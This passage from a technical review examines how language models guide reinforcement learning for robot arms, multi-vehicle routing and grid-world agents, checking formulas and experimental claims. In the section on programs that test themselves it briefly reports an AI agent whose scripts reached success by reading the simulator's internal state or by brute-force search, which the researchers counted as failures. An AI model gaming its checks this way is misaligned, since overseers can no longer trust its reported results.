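| 20,000 | 9.2% | 24.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.17% | 22.6% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 9.2% |

The expected number of steps the program takes over an unlimited run is $0.25/(1-\lambda)$, which is 5,000 in the first case and 250,000 in the second. These figures follow the pseudocode. The main text instead multiplies $p$ by $\lambda^k$ at step $k$. With $\lambda = 0.99995$, the program would then stop acting within a few hundred steps, after about 44 actions, so Chen and colleagues almost certainly ran the pseudocode version.

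RLingua gradually reduces the program's control but keeps the imitation term at full weight throughout training. It has no rule like that of Nair and colleagues, who stopped imitating wherever the critic rated the learner's own action higher. In Kickstarting, a student trained with a constant imitation weight barely outperformed its teacher. RLingua's learner still matched or beat its program on four of the five simpler tasks, so the critic's term must have been strong enough on those tasks to override imitation of the program's worse actions.

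### Results on the simpler tasks

The simpler tasks come from panda_gym, a set of simulated tasks for the Panda robot arm. Both RLingua and the baseline, plain TD3 without a language model's help, used hindsight replay. Each curve is an average over four random seeds.

On Reach, where the gripper only has to move to a given point, GPT-4's program succeeded every time, and RLingua reached a success rate of 0.8 in under 25% of the steps that the unaided learner needed. On Push, where the gripper pushes a cube to a target, RLingua needed under 50% of the unaided learner's steps. On Slide, where the target lies beyond the arm's reach, and on picking up and placing a cube, the unaided learner was still improving slowly after millions of steps, by which point RLingua had a much higher success rate.

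The shaded bands in these plots run from the worst seed to the best, so a failed run would be visible. But there are only four seeds, and heavy smoothing of the curves could hide short collapses. Correcting a draft program probably takes too few test runs to change the overall result.

### Why stacking failed

On Stack, the robot has to place two cubes at assigned locations, one on top of the other. GPT-4's program succeeded 44% of the time, but the learner that had its help throughout the early part of training almost always failed, as did the unaided learner.

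Chen and colleagues suggest that the task is too long, which makes rewards rarer and imitation harder. The way RLingua shares control probably makes this worse. Suppose that carrying a cube takes five steps and that an untrained learner opens the gripper on half of its turns. The program acts on a quarter of the steps, so the cube stays in the gripper with probability $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625$ at each step and $0.625^5 \approx 0.095$ over the whole carry. Stacking takes two carries, and the probability that both succeed is $0.095^2 \approx 0.009$. Even with a perfect program, a single placement would work about once in ten attempts and a stack about once in 110. A program with a 44% success rate that controlled whole episodes alone would complete about 44 stacks in 100 attempts.

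The decay rate may matter too. Stack used the same setting as Reach, so the program's share fell below 1% after about 65,000 steps, when a learner on a long task may still be making no progress. The slower setting would have kept the program in use for fifty times as long.

Chen and colleagues note that Stack can be split into two pick-and-place tasks, each of which RLingua learns to do perfectly. This works if someone makes the split and tells the learner which half it is in. For longer tasks, the learner needs a good program and must also either see complete successes or get the task in pieces short enough to finish by itself.

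### Twelve tasks out of 108

The harder tasks come from RLBench, a collection of simulated household chores such as closing a jar, opening a drawer or unplugging a charger. Chen and colleagues tested RLingua on 12 of them, using the code template. Its success rate exceeded 0.8 on all 12, while the unaided learner failed completely on 10. RLingua also did better than GPT-4's programs, whose paths sometimes ran into obstacles or went beyond the limits of the arm's joints.

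The 12 tasks are not a fair sample of RLBench, because Chen and colleagues drew them from the 34 of its 108 tasks on which they judged their method likely to work. They excluded about twenty tasks because the gripper has to move in an arc, as when closing a door, and GPT-4 could only produce paths made of straight segments. Others had too many stages for GPT-4 to get every nested condition right. In a third group, GPT-4 had trouble with the grasp. A symmetrical gripper works the same way at 90 degrees as at −90 degrees, but GPT-4's programs sometimes chose the angle that the arm's joints can't reach.

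The last group fails because of the learner's exploration, not because of GPT-4. In the cup-stacking task, the robot has to hold each cup by its brim. A learner that explores will eventually drop one, and a cup on its side is very hard to pick up again. Even a perfect program can't prevent this if the learner takes three quarters of the steps. Chen and colleagues propose forbidding the gripper to open in transit and would like a language model to supply such rules in the future.

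The 12 out of 12 result on RLBench therefore supports only the claim that reinforcement learning can fix clumsy movement in a program whose logic is right, even on tasks where reinforcement learning makes no progress by itself. Chen and colleagues expect no benefit when the logic is wrong, but they didn't test this.

RLingua also tests a policy trained in simulation on a real Panda arm, using a camera to locate the cubes. The arm put a cube into a container while somebody kept pushing the cube away with a stick, and it picked up lettered cubes in order. The paper reports these as successes but gives no success rate.

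### Letting the critic choose the grasp

RLingua uses one program, and so one way of handling the object. *LLM-TALE*, a method from Delft and Aachen, has the language model propose several. Luijkx, Ma and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that methods like RLingua depend heavily on the quality of the language model's actions and work largely with off-policy learners. Their motivating task is to put an open box into a cupboard without spilling its contents. The robot can pick up the box from the top or the side and set it down upright or flat. All of these options sound sensible in words, but the arm can't perform some of them, and others spill the contents.

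Before training starts, GPT-4o splits the task into "pick" and "transport" stages, lists the distinct ways to do each, and describes a gripper pose for each way. A program converts these into target poses. Then the learner's own value estimate decides which one to try. For a candidate pose $g_i$ in state $s$, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(i) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, V(s, g_i)\big)\; c_i.$$

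Here $V$ is the value estimate, $\beta$ is its weight, and $c_i$ is an uncertainty score that shrinks each time the learner tries option $i$, down to a fixed minimum. An earlier version of the work, Ma's Delft thesis *Language-Guided Semantic Affordance Exploration for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formula for critics that estimate $Q$. This formula replaces $V(s, g_i)$ with the $Q$ of the action the policy would take towards that pose.

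With $\beta = 5$ and values of 0.8 for the side grasp and 0.2 for the top grasp, the learner picks the side grasp 95% of the time if both uncertainty scores are equal. If the side grasp's score has fallen to a tenth of the top grasp's after many tries, the learner picks the side grasp only 67% of the time. It then tries the top grasp more often, in case 0.2 was an underestimate.

A simple hand-written controller moves the gripper in a straight line to the chosen pose, and the learner adds a correction to each movement. The learner also gets a continuous reward for approaching the pose. Each stage is short and has its own reward, which is a different solution to the problem that RLingua failed to solve on Stack. When Luijkx and colleagues tested stacking one cube on another, their method learned the task quickly and reliably with both TD3 and PPO. This does not prove that the language model's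 plan was responsible for the success, because RLingua had only a single reward at the end.

On the cupboard task, GPT-4o was not told that the box must stay upright. The learner discovered this through penalties, and after about 50,000 steps it settled on picking the box from the side and placing it upright. On a real arm, the learned policy succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts, while the straight-line plan alone hit the cupboard every time. Fifteen attempts are too few to estimate a precise success rate, but more than enough to show that the policy outperforms the plan. The simulated comparisons used only three seeds.

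One ablation in RLingua is directly relevant to demonstrations. It kept the rewards and the exploration but replaced the controller with a policy cloned from recordings of the controller. With TD3, this version had some success at picking up a cube but made no progress on stacking or on inserting a peg. The cloned policy broke down in unfamiliar states, which an exploring learner constantly reaches. Replacing the controller with recordings lost its most useful property, the ability to act sensibly from any state.

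### Copying the program instead

Two other methods from 2025 drop the critic and train by imitation. One is LLM-iTeach, which Werner, Chu and colleagues presented in *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Llama3-70b, an open model, writes a control program that supervises the learner at every step. If the movements that the learner and the program propose differ by less than 20 degrees in direction, the robot carries out the learner's action, which counts as correct. Otherwise the program's action replaces it. Corrections weigh more in training, so if 25 of an episode's 100 steps are corrections, each counts four times as much as an approved step.

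On four RLBench tasks, the learner averaged 93% after 400 episodes, against 88% for behaviour cloning from the program's recordings and 89% for the program itself. A published method with a human teacher averaged 91% after only 100 episodes, when LLM-iTeach was at 85%. A person therefore seems to teach more per episode, though the program can continue without human effort. Werner and colleagues credit the learner's advantage over the program to the exploration that comes from approving near misses. With a threshold of 0 degrees, so that the program corrected everything, the learner only matched the program. Discarding episodes that run out of time probably helps as well, since it removes many failures from the data without using a reward.

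*LLM Trainer* (George and Barati Farimani, 2025) starts from human demonstrations, sometimes only one. A language model picks out the key moments of the recording and notes how the gripper's position relates to nearby objects. For each new scene, the model shifts those key positions, a program adjusts the recorded path to fit, and the robot follows it. Only successful runs go into the training data.

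The quality of the notes varies a lot. On stacking two blocks, runs with fresh notes succeeded 34% of the time, and runs with the best set 89%. Before every run, George and Barati Farimani therefore draw a plausible success rate for each set, based on its record so far, and use the set with the highest draw. Draws for sets with short records vary widely, so those sets get some trials, while poor sets soon stop being chosen. Including the trials with bad notes, 79% of the stacking runs succeeded, about as many as with notes by a human expert (80%).

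Stacking gives the clearest comparison of what reaches the learner:

| Method | Task | Program or plan alone | Trained learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLingua | stack two cubes | 44% | close to 0 |
| LLM-iTeach | stack one block | 82% | 77% |
| LLM-iTeach | stack two blocks | 62% | 25% |
| LLM-iTeach | stack three blocks | 36% | 10% |
| LLM Trainer | stack two blocks | 89% | 87% |

In LLM-iTeach, the learner's success rate as a fraction of the program's drops with each added block, much as it did in RLingua. Part of the gap may arise because the program reads exact object positions, while the learner sees through a camera on the arm. LLM Trainer's learner succeeds nearly as often as its plan on a stacking task in the same simulator where RLingua failed, but it needed many successful demonstrations. It succeeded less than 1% of the time with 25 generated demonstrations, about 30% with 200, and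 87% with 400. This fits the idea that RLingua's learner saw too few finished stacks, although the two methods also differ in their networks and in the human recording that LLM Trainer starts from.

A policy trained to copy generated demonstrations can do worse than the plan that produced them. On a real robot, LLM Trainer needed 132 attempts to produce 100 successful runs of putting a mug in a drawer. A policy trained on those runs succeeded in 60% of 20 trials, compared with 80% for the plan. But the plan cannot adjust once it starts. When blocks drifted slowly across the table, it succeeded only 14% of the time, while a policy trained on 400 demonstrations with still blocks succeeded 80% of the time.

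### Programs that test themselves

The limits that Chen and colleagues listed in 2024 came largely from having GPT-4 answer only once or twice, with a person reporting what went wrong. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 itself reads the simulator's documentation, writes a script, runs it and revises it based on the result until it works or further attempts look pointless. On 14 tasks with randomly placed objects, it succeeded in 60 of 70 trials. Human advice mattered much less than in RLingua. Tips raised the success rate from 84.9% to 88.2% on the benchmark they came from, but lowered it from 85.7% to 81.4% on these 14 tasks.

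An agent that can run its own tests can also find shortcuts. In a different set of 50 tasks, Tsui and colleagues marked two successes as failures because one script had read the simulator's internal state and the other had searched exhaustively through final positions. The agent's scripts are also narrower than RLingua's program, because each one solves a particular scene and is closer to a recording than to a controller that works from any state. Tsui and colleagues suggest using the scripts as training data for other robot policies, which would be LLM Trainer's procedure without the human recording.

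Better programs also weaken the case for training a learner, since a program that works can be run on its own. Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenRUA* that Claude Opus 5, writing and running its own control code, reached 99% success on one robot benchmark and 87% on another. But reinforcement learning still has a role in tasks that need precision to within a few millimetres. Tsui and colleagues' agent never managed to insert a peg into a hole, and they attribute its consistent failures to the sub-centimetre precision that some tasks need. LLM-TALE, in which a learner corrects the plan's movements, did learn a peg insertion task from the same benchmark when it used TD3. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) proposes another combination for robot arms, in which the learner gets its first value estimates from the program's behaviour but does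 not copy the program's actions.

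## LEED: a language model plans routes for many vehicles and revises them

LORO and RLingua each train a single learner. When several agents learn together in the same environment, conditions keep changing for each of them because the others keep changing their behaviour, a problem called non-stationarity. For example, a vehicle that has discovered a fast street may find it jammed once nine other vehicles discover it too. LEED (LLM-empowered expert demonstrations), a method from September 2025, tries to stabilise training by giving every vehicle its own demonstrations. A language model plans all the routes, a traffic simulator runs them, and the language model revises them using the results.

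Two months later, the same group published a longer follow-up, RELED, in *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). RELED keeps LEED's learning rule but changes what the language model writes and what feedback it gets. The paper helps to test LEED because it repeats LEED's most puzzling formula and gives more detailed results.

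### A list of junctions for each vehicle

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, receives each vehicle's start and destination and the road network as a graph, meaning a list of junctions and the roads that connect them. It returns a list of waypoints for each vehicle. For a trip from junction 3 to junction 21, the list could be 3, 8, 14, 21. A program drives the simulated vehicle through these junctions, and the simulator records the vehicle's observations, actions and rewards as the demonstration.

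One reply therefore covers whole trips for all ten vehicles, but the lists can't account for a jam that forms on the way, and a single error can make a list unusable. For example, the vehicle can't follow the list above if no road leads from junction 8 to junction 14.

The learners observe less than GPT-3.5, whose map is privileged information. In RELED, a vehicle approaching a junction observes the junction's number, the number of the vehicle's destination and, for each exit, where the road leads and how freely traffic is moving on it. It then picks an exit. The vehicles can copy GPT-3.5's choices without the map because Duan and colleagues drew the starts and destinations once and kept them fixed in every run, so each vehicle can memorise which exit to take at each junction on its one trip. The results therefore don't test whether a trained vehicle could find its way to a new destination.

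### What the revisions change

Every five epochs (rounds of practice and training), LEED adds the learners' and demonstrators' trajectories to the prompt, and GPT-3.5 writes new routes. Over ten revisions, the share of valid routes rose from 74% to 100%, and the demonstrations' average reward rose from 478 to 503. LEED gets its feedback from the simulator's records, whereas in RLingua a person had to tell GPT-4 what was wrong with its program.

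Most of this gain is in validity, because the reward rose by only 5%. A short program could check the lists for missing roads before the first run, without any trajectories. The revisions also lengthened the prompt from 3,680 to 7,576 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads), or by about 390 per revision. At that rate, it would reach RELED's limit of 10,000 tokens after about 16 revisions, and RELED would then discard the oldest history.

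RELED makes 50 revisions, one every ten epochs, and makes the feedback more specific. It divides the vehicles at random into two groups. First one group drives GPT-3.5's routes while the other follows its own current policies, and then the groups swap roles. The program reports two things to GPT-3.5:

- the instructions during which the other group's reward fell unusually low
- for each vehicle, the instruction that its current policy was least likely to follow, scored as $\ln(1/\pi(a \mid o))$, where $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy would choose that action given what the vehicle observes

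An action the policy would take half the time scores 0.7, and one it would take 1% of the time scores 4.6. The score is meant to identify routes that disrupt the other vehicles or require a sudden change in behavior.

Duan and colleagues justify these two measures with a theorem. It limits how much the total reward $J$ of the other vehicles can change when a group switches from policies $\tilde\pi$ to policies $\hat\pi$:

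$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\tilde\pi) \le \frac{\sqrt{2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max|r| \; \sum_k D_k.$$

Here $r$ is the other vehicles' reward in one step, and $D_k$ is the largest divergence between vehicle $k$'s old and new policy. The printed proof has $D$ where the standard inequality it relies on gives $\sqrt{D}$, which is much larger for small changes. If $D$ is 0.01, its root is 0.1. Even with the root restored, the bound is too loose to be useful. With the discount factor of 0.99 that RELED uses, the fraction is about 14,000, but the two totals can never differ by more than 200 times the largest reward. The two measures may still be useful hints for a language model, but the theorem does not guarantee stable training.

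The revisions helped the learners. Without them, the trained vehicles reached a reward of 628 instead of 782 in Orlando, and 1,103 instead of 1,493 in Hong Kong. This ablation removes all the feedback at once, so it can't separate the effect of the two measures from the effect of showing GPT-3.5 what happened.

### Two value functions and one mixed loss

LEED's vehicles learn with PPO, which, unlike the off-policy learners in LORO and RLingua, trains the policy on trajectories that the policy has just produced. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) derives the basic rule for such methods. After each episode, the algorithm makes an action more likely if the return that followed was high and less likely if it was negative. Returns vary a lot between episodes, so the algorithm usually subtracts a baseline, the return that the state normally leads to. The difference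 is the advantage, $A$. The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that the action turned out better than usual.

In LEED, each vehicle has two value functions to serve as baselines. One, $V^a$, learns from the vehicle's own trajectories and the other, $V^e$, from the demonstrations. Each gives its own advantage and its own PPO loss, and the policy trains on a mixture of the two:

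$$L = \alpha\, L^a + (1-\alpha)\, L^e.$$

Because demonstrations have their own baseline, $V^e$, the demonstration loss stops reflecting that they are better than the vehicle's own driving once $V^e$ is accurate. Suppose that from a certain junction GPT-3.5's routes usually earn 500 and the vehicle's own driving earns 300. A demonstration that earns 500 has an advantage of 200 over the vehicle's own value function, but zero over $V^e$, because 500 is normal for a demonstration. The loss then only teaches the vehicle to prefer better demonstrations to worse ones. Early in training, $V^e$ is still inaccurate and probably close to zero, so any demonstration with a good reward gets a large positive advantage and the vehicle learns to copy it. Most of the imitation therefore probably happens early, regardless of the weight $\alpha$.

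### Which way does the weight move?

The weight changes during training according to

$$\alpha = \exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{K}\, D\right),$$

where $k$ is the current epoch, $K$ is the total number of epochs and $D$ is the distance between the vehicle's own trajectory and its demonstration. LEED measures this distance with dynamic time warping, a method for comparing two sequences that may run at different speeds. It matches every point of one sequence to at least one point of the other without going backwards, and adds up the differences between matched points. It chooses the matching that makes this sum smallest.

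Two vehicles on the same street might have positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, because the second waited at a light. A step-by-step comparison would find a difference from the third step on. Dynamic time warping matches both 2s to the first vehicle's single 2, so the distance is zero. If the second vehicle had instead taken a parallel street one unit away, each matched pair would add 1 to the distance. The scale of $D$ therefore depends on the units and the length of the trips.

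LEED describes the formula as a shift from imitation to independence. At first the vehicle drives very differently from the demonstrations, so $D$ is large, $\alpha$ is small and the demonstrations dominate. As the vehicle learns, $D$ shrinks, $\alpha$ grows and the vehicle's own experience dominates.

The formula does the opposite. At epoch 0 the exponent is zero, so $\alpha$ is 1 whatever the distance, and the vehicle trains only on its own experience. With the distances LEED's developers report, $\alpha$ falls to about 0.08 at epoch 25 and 0.016 at epoch 50, when the demonstrations carry more than 98% of the weight. The explanation leaves out the factor $k/K$. For $\alpha$ to rise, the distance has to shrink faster than $k$ grows, so between epochs 25 and 50 it would have to fall by more than half. These two values of $\alpha$ imply that it fell by only about a fifth.

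The program may rescale the distance before using it, but no constant factor would make the weight rise instead of fall. Dividing every distance by ten, for example, would give weights of 0.78 at epoch 25 and 0.66 at epoch 50, a slower decline.

RELED doesn't settle the question, because it repeats the formula and the explanation and mentions no rescaling. The distances it lists between GPT-3.5's first and revised routes are around 1,000, which makes the problem worse. If the vehicles' distances from the demonstrations are of similar size, $\alpha$ would drop to about 0.14 after the first of 500 epochs and to about two billionths after the tenth. Duan and colleagues also report that the vehicles' distance from the demonstrations falls quickly and then stays low. Once that distance is steady, the growing $k$ can only lower $\alpha$.

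The two weights are probably swapped in print. In their experiments with a fixed $\alpha$, Duan and colleagues call it the "expert weight" and blame the failure at 0.5 on too much imitation, which makes sense only if $\alpha$ multiplies the demonstration loss. Training would then begin with pure imitation and gradually shift to the vehicle's own experience, much like the schedule that worked best in Kickstarting. But the distance would then have the opposite of its intended effect, giving less guidance to a vehicle that strays far from its demonstration. On either reading, the formula contradicts part of its explanation, and only the code could show which version produced the results.

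*Beyond Joint Demonstrations*, by Yu and colleagues, determines how much agents should copy without using a schedule. It uses two discriminators, networks that learn to tell kinds of behaviour apart. One rewards each agent for acting like its own demonstration, and the other adjusts that reward according to whether the behaviour leads to the desired outcome. The agents learned policies close to the best possible even from imperfect demonstrations.

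### PPO's ratio on somebody else's data

There is a second difficulty in the demonstration loss. PPO collects a batch of trajectories with the current policy and then makes several updates from the same batch, so after the first update the data come from a slightly older policy. PPO corrects for this with a ratio:

$$\omega = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

If the old policy took an action 50% of the time and the new one takes it 60% of the time, the action's results count 1.2 times as much. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the policy in the denominator of this ratio must be the one that collected the data, and that the estimate becomes very noisy as the two policies move apart.

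LEED applies the same ratio to the demonstrations, with the vehicle's own previous policy in the denominator, even though GPT-3.5 chose those actions. Suppose GPT-3.5's route turns left at a junction where the vehicle would turn left 1% of the time. The demonstrator turned left with probability 1, so the correct ratio is $0.01/1 = 0.01$. LEED's ratio before the first update is $0.01/0.01 = 1$, which gives the left turn a hundred times too much weight. The demonstration loss therefore acts more like imitation weighted by each action's advantage, and no longer estimates the vehicle's expected reward.

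*Guided Exploration with Proximal Policy Optimization using a Single Demonstration* (Libardi, Dittert and De Fabritiis, 2020) uses the corrected version. The agent replays a human demonstration as if it had made a series of lucky choices itself. The demonstrator's policy gives each recorded action probability 1, and that 1 goes into the denominator. With one demonstration per task, the agent solved problems in a three-dimensional arena that plain PPO, behaviour cloning and a combination of the two did not, such as pushing a box into a gap and crossing it to reach a reward. Its final behaviour was also more efficient than the demonstration.

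The correction weakens updates for actions that the learner rarely takes, which are the ones it most needs to learn about. For an action that the learner takes 1% of the time, the corrected update is a hundredth as strong as LEED's. LEED may well learn faster at the start without the correction, but it gives up the guarantee that following the loss improves the vehicle's reward.

The ratio also limits how far the policy moves in one round, and LEED keeps that function. PPO ignores any gain from pushing the ratio outside a band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. An action at 1% can therefore rise to about 1.2% before the incentive disappears, and at that rate it would take 22 rounds to go from 1% to 50%. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs? (2026)* separates the two functions in language model training and shows that the correction is unnecessary as long as something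 still limits the size of the updates. This only partly supports LEED, because those experiments used data from slightly older versions of the same model, not from a different decision-maker.

The limit itself also looks wrong in print. The standard objective in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) multiplies the ratio and the clipped ratio by the advantage and then takes the smaller product. LEED and RELED take the smaller ratio first and multiply afterwards:

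| | Standard PPO | LEED and RELED, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Objective for one step | $\min(\omega A,\ \text{clip}(\omega) A)$ | $\min(\omega,\ \text{clip}(\omega))\, A$ |
| Good action ($A = 1$), $\omega = 1.5$ | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bad action ($A = -1$), $\omega = 0.5$ | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Bad action ($A = -1$), $\omega = 1.5$ | −1.5 | −1.2 |

The standard and printed objectives agree for good actions. For a bad action whose probability has already halved, the standard value stays at −0.8, so the optimiser gains nothing by reducing the probability further. The printed value keeps improving until the probability reaches zero, so the policy can abandon an action after a few unlucky trips. In the last row, where the bad action has become more likely, the standard objective pushes its probability back down, while the printed one is flat and doesn't correct it. This may be a notation error, since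 common software uses the standard form.

### Ten vehicles in Orlando and Hong Kong

The experiments with LEED used road maps of Orlando and Hong Kong, with ten vehicles, 100,000 training steps and five runs per method. In Orlando, LEED reached a reward of about 500, compared with about 400 for the comparison methods, which learn without demonstrations. In Hong Kong, LEED reached about 1,000, and the other methods reached 750 to 800.

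The vehicles' reward of 500 is about the same as GPT-3.5's own routes earned after ten revisions (503), so most of LEED's advantage could come from copying good routes. Training the vehicles is still useful in practice because a small network can then make the decisions on board from local observations, without a language model or the full map.

RELED's vehicles reached 782 in Orlando after training for 500,000 steps, outperforming GPT-3.5's demonstrations, which earned 685 after 50 revisions. Duan and colleagues found that the vehicles kept to the demonstrators' main corridors and moved some traffic onto side roads near junctions. The 500,000 steps are exactly 500 epochs of 1,000 steps, so they don't include the runs that produce the demonstrations. RELED makes two such runs every ten epochs. If each is as long as a training epoch, they add about 20% to the step count, which is too little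 to explain the gap between the methods.

Both studies tried replacing the changing weight with a fixed one, and GPT-3.5's routes with randomly sampled ones. RELED's final rewards, measured on 20 test runs, were:

| Version | Orlando | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Full RELED | 782 | 1,493 |
| Fixed $\alpha$ of 0.2 | 513 | 1,144 |
| Fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5 | −76 | 689 |
| Random routes, with shorter ones more likely | 443 | 1,061 |
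| No demonstrations (each vehicle learns alone with PPO) | 482 | 865 |

A fixed weight of 0.5 was worse than no demonstrations in both cities. In Orlando, its average trip took 1,690 time units, compared with 683 for vehicles that learned without demonstrations. This is the strongest evidence that the balance between the two losses matters. It also makes the unclear formula a more serious problem, because readers trying to reproduce the method can't tell which loss the weight applies to. The Orlando result for 0.5 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 359, and the training curves average only three runs.

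Vehicles trained with random routes started faster, but in Orlando they ended slightly below vehicles that had no help, so the quality of the demonstrations matters. That quality depends partly on the language model. After 50 revisions, routes from GPT-4 Turbo scored 753 and those from Llama-3.1-70b scored 708, against 685 for GPT-3.5. In LORO, a larger model made no clear difference. Duan and colleagues compared the language models only on their routes and trained the vehicles with GPT-3.5, so it isn't known whether better routes would also produce better drivers.

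With five to twenty vehicles, RELED had the highest median reward at every fleet size, and its reward fell more slowly than the other methods' as vehicles were added. This is the main evidence that the approach works with many learners, though twenty is still a small number for a method aimed at city traffic. GPT-3.5 has to plan for every vehicle in one reply, so both the reply and the feedback get longer with each added vehicle.

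### The planner that nobody tried

A standard shortest-path program can find a route through a known road network the size of the Orlando map (115 junctions and 269 road segments) in a fraction of a second, and the route never includes a road that doesn't exist. Neither LEED nor RELED uses such a program as the demonstrator. The random routes are not a substitute, because they are picked by chance from the available paths and so, by design, are often worse than the shortest one.

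RELED unintentionally comes close to such a test. GPT-3.5 writes Python code instead of listing junctions, and the code may call functions built into the simulator that drive a vehicle to any junction by the shortest or the fastest path. With these functions, 85% of GPT-3.5's plans ran after 50 revisions and earned 685 on average. When GPT-3.5 had to write out complete routes, as in LEED, 67% ran and they earned 429. A large part of the demonstrations' quality therefore comes from the simulator's route planner. A program that called the fastest-path function with the vehicle's destination would be a valid reply to RELED's prompt, and writing it would not require a language model.

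GPT-3.5 could still improve on that program by coordinating the vehicles, for example by sending some along a slightly longer road to keep the shortest one clear. RELED's feedback about disturbances to other vehicles is meant to encourage this. But in the lighter traffic setting, only ten of the hundred vehicles follow GPT-3.5's plans, and they may rarely get in each other's way. Another run of the experiment, with the fastest-path program in place of GPT-3.5 and everything else unchanged, would test whether the language model contributes more than the program does.

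## LLM4Teach: a language model advises at the states the learner reaches

A recorded demonstration, such as one of LEED's routes, does not help a learner that has left it. When a teacher gives advice instead, the learner acts and the teacher reports what it would have done in each state the learner reaches, as in DAgger and Kickstarting. *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model as the teacher. Its method, LLM4Teach, is early work and used ChatGLM-turbo and Vicuna-7b, which are far weaker than current models.

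Recent robotics work supports giving a learner advice over giving it recordings. In *Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one robot policy, the student, to copy several specialist policies. These policies build each movement out of random noise in small steps, so Ni and colleagues could vary both which policy moved the robot and which carried out those steps. On two sets of long tasks, success was highest when the student did both and the specialists only supplied corrections. The specialists were trained robot policies, though, so this result doesn't show how good an untrained language model's advice is.

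### Choosing among ready-made skills

Most of the experiments use MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent has to find a key and unlock an exit door. Of the four versions, SimpleDoorKey is the basic task. In ColoredDoorKey, the key has to match the colour of the door. LavaDoorKey adds deadly squares, and DivergedDoorKey has two exit doors, either of which the agent can use.

ChatGLM-turbo chooses among five skills that Zhou and colleagues supplied: explore, go to an object, pick it up, drop it, and open something. Each skill is a hand-written program that produces exactly one movement, such as a left turn, in any given state. The "go to" skill uses A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. The teacher therefore consists of the language model and these programs.

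A program lists the objects in the agent's view, and any object it is holding, in a short sentence. The prompt tells the model to summarise the scene, reason about it and name a skill. The program asks the same question several times, and the share of replies that name a skill serves as its probability. The teacher's policy is then

$$\pi_T(a \mid s) = \sum_k \Pr{}_{\text{LLM}}(k \mid c(s))\; \pi_k(a \mid s),$$

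where $c(s)$ is the description of state $s$ and $\pi_k$ is skill $k$. With an open model, the program can instead read the probabilities directly from the numbers the model computes for each possible reply, which is cheaper.

Zhou and colleagues compared both versions of soft advice on DivergedDoorKey with hard advice, in which the teacher treats a single reply as a certain instruction. The two soft versions worked about equally well, and both taught the student faster than hard advice. Soft advice should help most on this task because it can give some probability to each of the two doors.

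### One state worked through

An illustration in the paper shows an agent that sees a red key and a blue key. The teacher's probabilities are 0.12 for exploring, 0.44 for going to one of the keys, 0.01 for going to the other and 0.43 for picking up the red key. Suppose that both keys are several squares away, that exploring and going to the first key both start with a step forward, and that going to the second starts with a left turn. The student chooses among six movements:

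| Movement | Teacher | Untrained student | Student that has learned to step forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.12 + 0.44 = 0.56 | 0.167 | 0.90 |
| Pick up | 0.43 | 0.167 | 0.02 |
| Turn left | 0.01 | 0.167 | 0.02 |
| Three others | 0 | 0.167 each | 0.02 each |

The student trains with PPO on a loss of the same form as Kickstarting's:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s \left[ \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi_T(a \mid s)}{\pi_S(a \mid s)} \right].$$

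The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the student's policy $\pi_S$ equals the teacher's and grows as the two policies become more different. It is 1.06 for the untrained student and 1.05 for the student that has learned to step forward, even though stepping forward is right and trying to pick up a distant key achieves nothing. The penalty is zero only if the student copies the teacher exactly, including trying to pick up an out-of-reach key 43% of the time. The example descriptions in the paper list objects without distances, so the model may lack the information to determine whether a key is within reach.

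How much this matters depends on the weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 10$, the penalty in this state is about 10.5, while the best possible return for the whole task is about 1. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.1, and the student can learn from the reward to ignore the mistake.

### Fading the teacher out

In MiniGrid, $\lambda$ starts at 10 and falls linearly to 0.1 over the first 1,000 training rounds. It stays at 0.1 until round 2,000 and then drops to zero, after which the student learns from reward alone.

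Each round collects ten episodes, so the teacher advises on 20,000 episodes in total. At 30 to 150 steps per episode, that is 0.6 to 3 million states. Asking one question per state would take one to five weeks at one second per reply. But many states share the same description, so a program that stores the replies could avoid most of these queries.

Zhou and colleagues tried three other schedules on ColoredDoorKey, and all of them failed. One kept the weight at 0.1 until round 2,000, and the other two lowered it linearly from 10 to zero, over 1,000 and 2,000 rounds. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the student's behaviour becomes unstable for a while when the teacher's advice stops, and that the period of light advice lets it adjust. The weight in the 1,000-round schedule is always within 0.1 of the weight in the successful one, so the method seems to need careful tuning. As a rule of thumb,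 they recommend ending the first stage when the penalty stops shrinking and removing the teacher after twice as many rounds.

Even fading the teacher out gradually doesn't guarantee that the student keeps what it learned. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026) used an eight-billion-parameter model trained on security texts to teach a PPO agent to defend a simulated computer network. Students with a fading teacher matched its performance, then declined towards that of an agent trained without a teacher. A student that only copied the teacher and never trained on the reward ended up performing better. The researchers tested several ways to stabilise the hand-over, but none consistently beat the teacher. They think this is because a network can have several good defences, and the reward may favour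 a different one from the teacher's, so the student has to unlearn part of what it copied.

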